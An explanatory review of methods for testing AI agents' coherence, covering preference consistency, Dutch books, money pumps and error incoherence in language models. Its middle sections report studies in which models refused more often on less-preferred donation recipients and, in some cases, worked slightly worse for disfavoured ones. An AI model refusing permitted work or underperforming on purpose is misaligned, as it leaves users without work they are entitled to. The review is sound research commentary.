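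Computing this score for the 16 configurations would require the individual answers, but the published percentages limit how many curves can pass both the strict measure and the trend test. That share is at most the lower of the two percentages and at least their sum minus 100. It lies between 38.1% and 58.0% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, the model that came top. It is higher for two models without reasoning: at least 58.6% for GLM-4.5-Hybrid and at least 61.5% for Nemotron-3-Super.

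Only GPT-5.4-Nano's gain from reasoning is certain to be real, because its share is at most 25.3% with reasoning off and at least 35.0% with it on. For Mini and the full GPT-5.4, the possible ranges with reasoning off and on overlap, so their gains could be real or could come from flatter curves.

Both conditions assume that repeated trials are independent. Ajayi and colleagues ran every trial at temperature 0, which makes the model pick the most probable word each time, so ten repeats of the same question in the same order are mostly copies. Ten repeats in each of the two orders therefore contain little more information than one trial in each, and a test that treats them as 20 independent trials will find too many significant trends. A tester should sample at a higher temperature or spread the trials over several wordings.

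### From answers to actions

A model could pass all these tests without acting on its preferences outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues began to look beyond the questionnaire by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues went further and made models carry out the tasks they chose, but the models were still answering a direct question about what they preferred.

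In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested three other activities. They measured five unnamed frontier models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, using all 2,556 pairs. As a check, each model also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers then asked the models new questions in separate conversations, without telling them to act on their preferences.

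The model's advice closely followed its own preferences. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give to, the ranking derived from the model's advice correlated with its preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. However, these questions resemble the original ones, so the result may show little more than consistency between two wordings.

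Refusals are better evidence, because nobody asked the models which recipients they would rather not discuss. The researchers repeated each donation question up to 100 times until the model answered it. All five models refused more often when the question involved less-preferred recipients, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

Preferences had little effect on the quality of the models' work. The models answered 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short passages, and each prompt said that a correct answer would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred.

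Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on two sets of agent tasks, GAIA (research questions that require tools) and Cybench (hacking challenges), but they warn that these tests could have missed small effects. With five runs per task for each of five preferred and five unpreferred recipients, the 53 GAIA tasks gave 1,325 runs per group and the 16 Cybench tasks gave 400. If models solved about half the tasks and the runs were independent, the tests could reliably detect only differences of at least about 5 percentage points on GAIA and 10 on Cybench, whereas the effect on the reading questions was below 1 point.

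Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect longer pieces of writing. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas. Three areas concerned saving lives, compared by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area, so the preferences were highly coherent when judged by new pairings.

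The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing what was at stake. The researchers also varied the prompt in other ways, to check that the judges could detect a difference in effort:

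| Versions compared | Share of comparisons won by the first | Clear effects among 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against unpreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Urging the model to do its best against no urging | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | Not given |

The models could write better or worse essays, but offering them a prize they preferred did not make them write better. This held even when the differences in utility were larger and when the models could reason before writing. The models were not already doing their best, because urging them easily improved on the ordinary prompt, while offering preferred outcomes did not.

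The count of 0 out of 28 makes the result look stronger than it is. Each combination had 300 comparisons, and after correcting for 28 tests, a preferred outcome had to win about 59% of its comparisons to count as a clear effect. The average is more informative, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so any overall effect is probably small.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual questionnaires do not find desires that motivate a model, and that a worrying preference found this way is not necessarily a safety problem. This is a fair conclusion about rewards for good writing, but it would go too far to say that outcomes never affect a model's work, because harmful outcomes made the writing worse. In three of the four areas, even the unpreferred outcomes were lives saved, so the main comparison was usually between two good results. Developers had probably trained the models to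 avoid the harmful outcomes, and this training, rather than the fitted utilities, may explain why those outcomes made the writing worse.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for why preferences have weak effects on performance. Training to be helpful may override a model's preferences during a task, in which case the preferences could reappear where that training is weaker. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training data, strong enough to determine a forced choice but not to guide work. Neither study's results can distinguish between these explanations.

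Games allow a more direct comparison, because a player's choices determine the outcomes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to questionnaire answers and uses them to predict the final round of several games, when players have no later rounds to plan for. The predictions cover the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the effect on the environment. Predictions and results differed most consistently on the model's own payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the mismatch varied by game and model.

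A test of whether preferences guide action should include outcomes the agent ranks as bad, not only better and worse prizes. It also needs a condition known to change performance, such as urging the model to do its best, and enough trials to detect a small effect. If the preferred outcome really wins 53% of comparisons, the tester needs about 2,200 comparisons for an 80% chance of a significant result.

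## Testing whether an agent can be made to lose for certain

A tester can also look for bets or trades that the agent would accept and that would certainly leave it worse off. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. But they prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate professorship, because each time they gain prestige for a small cut in pay. The dean charges $20 for every change of contract. After three changes, the candidate is back with the original offer and $60 poorer.

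### Why a sure loss is hard to explain away

A tester who reports a circular preference may have to argue about whether the outcomes were the same. The $60 loss is harder to dispute if the tester named money as the resource before the first offer and the candidate wants money, because the candidate has then paid for something they could have kept for free.

Someone could still reply that the candidate values "the professorship, after trying two others" more than the professorship alone. Gustafsson answers with a rule much like Broome's, under which a difference counts only if it can justify a preference. A tester can leave that argument unsettled but has to check that the agent values the resource. One way is to offer the same item at two prices 40 times. An agent that ignores the price will pick the cheaper offer about 20 times, while one that wants to save money will pick it nearly every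 time. A language model that spends imaginary credits carelessly may not value them, in which case its losses are not evidence of incoherence.

The loss must also come from the agent's own inconsistency. A bettor who has already seen tomorrow's share prices can take money from even a coherent agent. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in these arguments as a bookie who knows no more than the agent does.

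### Turning probabilities into bets

An agent's stated probability for an event can be treated as the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that the stated probabilities for a finite list of events fit a single probability distribution if and only if no set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss. A set of bets that does guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. For example, an agent that gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 50% to no rain will buy both tickets for $1.10 and get back exactly $1, so it loses 10 cents whether or not it rains.

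The size of the guaranteed profit provides a graded score. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, begin by listing every outcome that the events can distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. Let pᵢ be the agent's probability for event i, and bᵢ the bettor's stake on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. Then

arbitrage profit = max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

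The bettor chooses the stakes that make the worst result as good as possible. Total stakes are limited because otherwise a bettor with any sure profit could double it by doubling every bet. This problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The tester doesn't need to know what actually happened. In the rain example, the bettor stakes half a unit on each ticket and makes 0.05.

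In one example, Andrews and Sarkar asked a model about a share's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a unit on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a unit on the wide range for 0.2722. Whatever the share does, the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps 0.0111.

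The arbitrage profit also equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast. Raising the two low probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the high one by 0.0111 makes the forecast coherent, and no smaller adjustment would be enough. A profit of 0.011 therefore means at least one stated probability has to move by 1.1 percentage points.

### Fifteen models forecast share prices

Andrews and Sarkar applied this measure to 15 models and 100 stock-days (each one company's shares on one date in late 2025). They divided the next day's return into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. For each event, they showed the model the previous 60 daily returns and asked for a probability to four decimal places. They asked each question in a new session, as if different users were asking.

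The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0) from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and only 32 in Brier score. The rankings by profit and by Brier score still mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

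Part of the contrast arises because next-day returns are so hard to predict that no model can be much more accurate than another. If returns followed a bell curve centred on zero, a forecaster who knew only that curve would have a Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14 events, near the middle of the models' range. Accuracy could vary more on questions where knowledge is more useful.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced incoherence almost to zero, to about the level that rounding would produce. Pairing each event with its opposite also reduced it, while pairing less closely related events increased it. Averaging five answers helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, so the incoherence was mostly systematic rather than random.

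Irrelevant remarks raised the profit more, in some cases about tenfold. Most of the seven remarks tested increased it significantly, including one about having drunk coffee that morning. Two of the worst were an expression of optimism and a confession of ignorance followed by a gut feeling of "around 70%". A remark like the last one can create incoherence even if it affects every answer in the same way. Suppose it moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. An event at 40% rises to 43%, its opposite rises from 60% to 61%, and the two add up to 104%. A bettor can make 0.02 per unit from that pair alone.

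*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar difference between separate and joint questions when it tested three models on 30 sets of related questions about politics, economics and other current events. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and type of violation. When the related questions shared a chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. These models can apply the rules of probability when they see the related questions together. A tester should therefore ask the questions jointly to learn whether a model can be coherent, and separately to learn whether its separate answers express one set of beliefs.

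### What the profit score can miss

A forecaster can avoid every Dutch book and still be useless. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150%, which is wrong but perfectly coherent. The same problem appeared in practice when Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained models to resist Dutch books. A model with 7 billion parameters had almost no incoherence, but it was also nearly certain about most questions.

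The control agents for this test are easy to work out by hand:

| Forecaster | Profit from one event and its opposite | Profit from all 14 events |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of the same outcome every time | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the same bell curve for every share | 0 | 0 |
| Answers 50% to everything | 0 | 0.25 |
| Answers with random numbers | 0.17 on average | At least 0.34 on average |

The first two forecasters don't use the data, so a tester should always report accuracy alongside the profit. If the real events have not happened yet, the tester can measure accuracy by mixing in questions with known probabilities, such as the chance of rolling at least ten with two dice. The 50% forecaster passes when the tester asks only about opposites, but it does worse than any of the 15 models on the full set because it gives 50% to each of four separate ranges, for a total of 200%.

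Adding events to a list can raise the profit but never lower it, since the bettor can always ignore the new tickets. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions. The profit also depends on how closely the events are related. Andrews and Sarkar compared lists of equal length and found that the average profit was 0.0021 higher when the questions about two days were more tightly linked.

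Rounding also limits how low a score can be. An answer rounded to four decimal places is at most 0.00005 from the intended one, so rounding alone can't create a profit larger than this. A tester who asked for whole percentages might mistake rounding for incoherence, because the limit would then be 0.005, more than twice GPT-OSS-120B's average.

### Selected checks and complete ones

The linear program needs a list of every possible outcome, and even thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions can be answered in over a billion combinations. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) avoids this problem by testing ten rules of probability, each on small groups of questions. One rule requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Another requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability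 of both.

Their bettor trades in a market where prices move with each purchase, which makes errors near 0% and 100% more expensive. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

On the logarithmic measure, probabilities of 50% and 60% score about 0.010, the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for a violation. Probabilities of 89% and 1% score about 0.057, although their total is also ten points away from 100%. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives both pairs 0.05. The logarithmic measure is better if the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk matters more to users than the difference between 50% and 60%.

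OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, exceeded the threshold on 58% of the pairs of opposites made from questions on forecasting websites. Across forecasters, a lower average profit went with better accuracy, with correlations of 0.62 on those questions and 0.49 on questions made from news articles. The correlations varied widely by rule. For conditional probabilities they were 0.92 and 0.71, and for opposites they were 0.60 and −0.36.

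Some rules may be worse guides because an uninformative forecaster can pass them. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything satisfies three of their ten rules, but by their own formulas it satisfies seven. It fails only the two rules that multiply conditional probabilities and the one about an event that happens without another.

Testing claims in small groups can also miss a violation. Suppose an agent gives each of three candidates for the same job a 50% chance. Any two of these answers are coherent, since the third candidate might have no chance, but all three add up to 150%. A bettor could sell the agent a bet on each candidate that pays a third of a unit if that candidate gets the job. The bettor would receive 0.50 for the three bets, pay out at most 0.33 and keep at least 0.17. Dragonevskiy describes testing in small groups as restricting the bettor to combining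 a few claims at a time. A restricted bettor can never make more than an unrestricted one, so the test gives a lower bound on the agent's incoherence.

### Calculating a money pump from purchases

The corresponding measure for choices is the money pump index. Recall the agent with $12 who bought 3 kilos of beans on Monday and 3 kilos of rice on Tuesday. Each day it could have had the other day's food for $9. A trader who owns the rejected food could therefore charge at least $3 on each day for exchanging it for the food the agent prefers. The index for such a cycle is

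(total spent − total cost of the next purchase in the cycle, at each day's prices) / total spent,

which here is (24 − 18)/24 = 0.25. The CCEI gives the same loss in this case, but not if Tuesday's purchase changes:

| Tuesday's purchase | Loss by the CCEI (1 − CCEI) | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kilos of rice | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 kilos of rice, 1⅓ kilos of beans | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 1 5/7 kilos of each | 0 | 0.125 |
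| Slightly less rice and more beans than that | 0 | 0 |

The money pump index adds up all the links in the cycle, so it still detects the violation in the third row. But it drops from 0.125 to 0 when the agent buys a few grams less rice, because Tuesday's purchase then costs more than $12 at Monday's prices and the cycle disappears.

Real data usually contain many overlapping cycles. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example in which three purchases form three cycles, with indices of 0.250, 0.125 and 0.200 and an average of 0.192. With 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Kader estimates the average by sampling cycles at random, which took seconds on the supermarket records of 396 households. The results were close to those from cycles of four purchases or fewer, so a tester with similar data can reasonably use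 only those shorter cycles.

Andrews argues for tests like these because, by de Finetti's and Afriat's theorems, an agent passes if and only if some probability distribution or utility function fits its answers. Once an agent passes, no further analysis of the same answers could show that it broke that standard of rationality. The agent could still fail on new questions or under a stricter standard.

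One stricter standard requires beliefs and preferences to fit together. Suppose an agent can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains on a certain day and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. With $10 to spend, it buys 12 rain tickets at 60 cents and 7 dry tickets at 40 cents. With $100 and the prices swapped, it buys 120 dry tickets at 60 cents and 70 rain tickets at 40 cents. These choices satisfy GARP because the agent could not have afforded the second purchase with its first budget. But unless the agent enjoys risk, it would buy more of the more expensive ticket only if it thought that weather more likely. The first purchase therefore implies that it thinks rain is more likely than not, and the second implies the opposite. Andrews describes a 2015 theorem by Echenique and Saito that gives the exact condition for a single set of beliefs and a single utility function to fit such choices. Choices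 can violate this condition even though they pass each simpler test, and Andrews knew of no one who had applied it to a language model's choices.

### Trading with the agent over several turns

All the profits so far were calculated by assuming that the agent would accept each bet or trade at the price its earlier answers imply, but a model might state inconsistent probabilities and then refuse to bet. Andrews mentions that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) constructed Dutch books and money pumps from language models' inconsistent answers and proposed ways to repair the answers. To find out whether a model would really lose, a tester has to offer it the bets and trades.

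Suppose an agent starts with item A and some credits, and each swap costs one credit. The tester offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and stops at the first refusal. In other conversations, the tester goes round in the opposite direction. The first two agents below give the wrong answer to 5% of offers:

| Agent | Completes A → C → B → A | Completes A → B → C → A |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | 86% | 0.01% |
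| Ranks A first, B second and C third | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Accepts every offer | 100% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Refuses every offer | 0% | 0% |

Only offering the trades in reverse distinguishes circular preferences from agreeableness, which is common in language models. A single completed circle is weak evidence of circular preferences, because the agent with a firm ranking sometimes loses three credits too. If it accepts C by mistake, it is right to pay to return to A.

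The tester also needs to record every refusal, because an agent that refuses everything can't lose, whatever its preferences. Some offers should be plainly good, such as a better item for no fee. If the agent turns these down too, it isn't judging the trades on their merits, and avoiding losses doesn't count as passing.

### Agents that plan ahead

An agent with circular preferences can also avoid exploitation by thinking ahead. If the job candidate knows that the dean will make three offers, they can reason backwards from the last. They would accept the third change, so accepting the second would lead back to the original contract with $60 gone. They therefore pay $20 for the first change, refuse the second, and leave with the assistant professorship. They haven't been exploited, because they paid for something they prefer to their original offer.

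Gustafsson designed another money pump for people who plan in this way. The dean now starts by offering to end the meeting for $20, leaving the candidate with the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers a free swap to the associate professorship. If they refuse that, the dean offers a swap to the assistant professorship. The candidate knows they would accept the last offer, so the second is really a choice between associate and assistant professor, and they would choose associate. The first offer is then a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship. They prefer the full professorship even after losing $20, so they pay, although they could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

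The two pumps together reveal how an agent with circular preferences makes its decisions:

| How the agent decides | Three paid changes | One fee at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Considers each offer alone | Loses $60 | Loses nothing |
| Reasons backwards from the last offer | Buys one change and stops | Loses $20 |
| Sticks to a plan of refusing everything | Loses nothing | Loses nothing |

A tester should run both pumps, announcing all the offers in advance in half of the conversations and revealing them one at a time in the rest. The number of offers should be fixed and finite, because an endless series seems able to make even an agent with faultless preferences lose. Gustafsson discusses one in which each offer is better than the last, but anyone who accepts them all must give everything back and pay a fee.

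Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to stick to a plan one no longer prefers, and so does not accept the third row as a defence of circular preferences. But an AI agent might still stick to such a plan, perhaps because its instructions forbid trading. Asking the agent about pairs of options in separate conversations can still reveal that its preferences are circular.

### Options the agent does not rank

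An agent may have no preference between two options without being indifferent. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who is indifferent would choose the egg if it came with an extra dollar, but someone who can't compare the two may still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It makes the agent's preferences incomplete, so no expected-utility function can represent them.

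An agent with gaps can lose money through swaps that don't go against its preferences. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Thornley argues that the owner can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg, they would keep the album. Thornley shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can plan ahead.

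Thornley argues against the claim, often made in AI safety, that certain theorems show any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will throw away something it values. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem, which is also cited, assumes complete and transitive preferences. So a zero score means something different in each kind of test. If no Dutch book exists, the agent's stated probabilities are coherent, but an agent that no money pump works on may still have no utility function.

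Gustafsson thinks that a money pump can force even a careful agent with gaps to pay. Suppose the owner of the egg faces these offers in order, and the first one they accept ends the series:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The owner might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so they accept the third to avoid the risk of getting the same album for a dollar more. The second offer is then a choice between the album and the egg minus $2, and again they might choose either. To avoid the risk of paying $2, they pay $1 at the start, although refusing every offer would have cost nothing.

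Thornley's policy blocks this pump, because an owner who has refused to pay $1 will not later pay $2. Gustafsson objects that the chance to pay only $1 is gone by the second offer, so it is a sunk cost, and a rational agent should consider only the options still open. Thornley answers that the argument about AI concerns what advanced agents will do, and they could well adopt a policy that protects them without making them act against their preferences. Thornley has the better case on that question, since an agent's memory of earlier offers can affect its choices whether or not it should. But his argument shows only that such agents are possible, not that any existing model is one.

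A tester can look for gaps by improving one option. If a model picks the egg over the album about half the time, the tester adds $100 to the egg and checks that the model nearly always prefers the egg with $100 to the egg alone. If it does, but still picks the improved egg over the album only half the time, a gap explains this better than indifference does. Ajayi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared improved outcomes with a third outcome. Very noisy preferences could produce the same pattern, so the tester should try several amounts.

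Thornley's policy also requires memory, which a tester can supply or remove. In half of the conversations, the transcript shows that the agent had the egg and swapped it for the album. In the other half, the agent starts with the album. Both groups are then offered the egg minus a dollar in exchange for the album. Suppose the agent accepts in 40 of 100 conversations without the history but in only 2 of 100 with it. The agent is then relying on the history to avoid the loss, and it could lose money in any product that starts each conversation afresh.

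## Testing agents on tasks with repeated attempts

AI agents mostly do work, such as repairing a program or managing a portfolio. A tester can check an agent's coherence on that work by giving it the same task many times and comparing the results. If the agent fails in the same way every time, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or it may lack a skill. If it fails in a new way each time, it may have no steady goal, or it may be trying hard at something it can only just do. Several published measures do not distinguish between these explanations, and some give a perfect score to an agent that does nothing.

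### Dividing error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error on each question into two parts. Squared bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how widely its separate answers scatter around that average. The two add up to the whole error. Over a set of questions,

error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

The score ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its average answer is right and all its error comes from variation between attempts. Hägele and colleagues associate low scores with a model that pursues the wrong goal, and high scores with industrial accidents.

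In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (general knowledge) and a set about AI safety, which included questions about how the model would respond to being switched off. The models also tried to repair 500 faults in real software from SWE-bench, which uses unit tests (small automatic checks) to check whether a repair works. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, so some of the measured variance comes from changes in framing.

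Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning in every setting. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had higher error-incoherence and nearly the same accuracy. But when they raised the models' reasoning budgets through the developers' settings, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

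Model size had no consistent effect. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

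### What a good model scores

The arithmetic below, which Hägele and colleagues did not publish, tries the measure on a question with two possible answers. It uses squared error, one of the versions they report. Write the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1). If the model is right with probability q, its average answer is (q, 1 − q), and

bias² = (1 − q)² + (1 − q)² = 2(1 − q)²

variance = q × 2(1 − q)² + (1 − q) × 2q² = 2q(1 − q)

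error = 2(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q) = 2(1 − q).

Dividing the variance by the error leaves q, so error-incoherence on such a question is simply the model's success rate.

A model that is right 90% of the time on every question scores 0.9, while one that always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong and the rest right scores 0. Both are right 90% of the time overall, and the measure correctly distinguishes how they fail. But if the first model improves to 99%, its score rises to 0.99, even though two of its answers to the same question now disagree only 2% of the time instead of 18%. A model that answers by coin toss scores only 0.5. The same happens with each unit test in SWE-bench, because a pass also counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and the error is squared.

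The main published figures use a logarithmic error, which makes the effect stronger. Graham and colleagues worked out what it does when each attempt gives a single letter. If g is the share of attempts with the correct answer and m is the share with the model's commonest answer, then

error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m)/(1 − g).

Whenever the commonest answer is correct, m equals g and almost all the error counts as variance. On a two-answer question the versions compare as follows:

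| Success rate | Squared error | Logarithmic error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.60 | About 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | About 1 |

Graham and colleagues confirmed this by running invented answers through the original code. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, and one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. The formula applies to the comparisons of model size within Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, where the models answered with a letter. The frontier models in the main figures instead stated a probability for each option.

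The effect can create a trend with size on its own. Imagine a small and a large model on 100 questions:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong, in the same way | 30 | 2 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 20, at 80% each | 20, at 90% each |
| Questions it always gets right | 50 | 78 |
| Answers that differ from its commonest answer | 4% | 2% |
| Error-incoherence (logarithmic) | 0.12 | 0.50 |

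The large model varies half as often, but its error-incoherence is four times as high because it makes so few consistent mistakes.

### Other measures of the same answers

Graham and colleagues then re-analysed the raw answers from the three model families with four other measures: the entropy of the answers (a standard measure of spread), how often two attempts disagree, how often an attempt differs from the most common answer, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, and the same happened on GPQA.

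This re-measurement undermines the claim that larger models are less consistent, but it doesn't settle how they fail. Hägele and colleagues studied what a model's errors consist of, while the four other measures largely track how often its answers vary. As accuracy rises, answers tend to vary less, but the remaining errors tend to be less consistent because few consistent mistakes are left. The four measures also give a perfect score to a model that answers "A" to everything.

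When a question has more than two options, a tester can measure how consistent a model's errors are, separately from how frequent they are, by calculating how often two wrong answers agree. Suppose a model gets 12 of 30 attempts wrong on a question with four options. If all 12 wrong answers are "B", 100% of the pairs agree. If they divide equally among the three wrong options, 27% agree, close to the 33% expected from guessing. This score does not rise automatically with accuracy. A tester should also check whether unrelated models choose the same wrong option, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

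The finding about reasoning length is harder to explain by accuracy. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, and if the questions within each group were equally difficult, lower accuracy would have reduced error-incoherence, but it rose. Mistakes in the answer key could still contribute. Hägele and colleagues assume there are none, but a good model will consistently be marked wrong on an easy question with a wrong key, which adds bias to the easy group.

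The 175-question test that Graham and colleagues built for themselves avoids answer keys, because its judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, only sorts the answers into incompatible positions. If pₖ is the share of answers in position k, the effective number of positions is

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

Twenty answers split evenly between two positions score 2, while a 19-to-1 split scores 1.22. The version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4, compared with 1.06 for the commercial models. The judge correctly sorted 87 artificial sets of answers. When it was given real sets again in a new order, it gave the same result 92% of the time on whether there was more than one position.

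Lost ability explains at most part of the gap. The insecure-code version solved 78% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 94% for the original GPT-4.1. But another version, trained on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, solved 95% and still contradicted itself more than the commercial models did. It was as likely to name Hitler when asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was. The test does not penalize idle agents, because a model that refuses every question holds one position throughout and gets a perfect score.

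### The critics and the authors' replies

On an online forum, one of the paper's authors agreed with critics that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent under the paper's measure, but added that a rock has no score until someone defines what it is supposed to achieve. In a reply, the authors proposed a narrower name for what they measure, "cross-sample error-consistency". They distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single transcript resemble each other. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and call its relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent". They describe its rise on long tasks as their most robust finding.

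Another critic questioned the link between longer attempts and inconsistent errors. A short argument may support only one or two of a question's options, while a longer one can reach any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. Comparing short and long attempts at the same question does not rule this out. The experiment with reasoning budgets comes closer to a fair test because the researchers set the budget themselves. Larger budgets had only a small effect in that experiment, and mostly made errors more consistent. Long reasoning is therefore a sign that errors will be inconsistent, but the evidence doesn't show that making a model reason for longer causes the inconsistency.

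Variation can also be deliberate. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses moves unpredictably, so a tester who treats one move as correct would count that skill as variance.

The most important objection for long tasks is that an agent can fail consistently without having a wrong goal. The smaller networks in the imitation experiment had more bias because they were worse at the task, and nobody would call them misaligned. A tester has to find out what an agent can do before interpreting its failures.

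### Scoring an agent against its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully models use the abilities they have. They define

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its skills allow − random result).

In one of the four tasks, the model is given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%, or 1 cm for a 10 cm block. Averaging four readings halves the typical error.

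Everitt and colleagues first measure the model's errors when it estimates the height of a single block. To find the best result its skills allow, they then simulate an agent that makes errors of that size on every block and picks the two that seem tallest. With four blocks, a random tower averages 15 cm and a perfect one averages 17 cm. Suppose the simulated agent's towers average 16.8 cm, but the model's average 16.2 cm. The model's goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

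Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each attempted every task 30 times at each number of blocks. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and started building anyway. GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers.

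Everitt and colleagues tested whether a longer conversation made the models worse at measuring. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the full task. The models still generally did better than on the full task, so length did not fully explain their worse results there. Encouragement helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, but didn't bring it up to the level its skills allowed.

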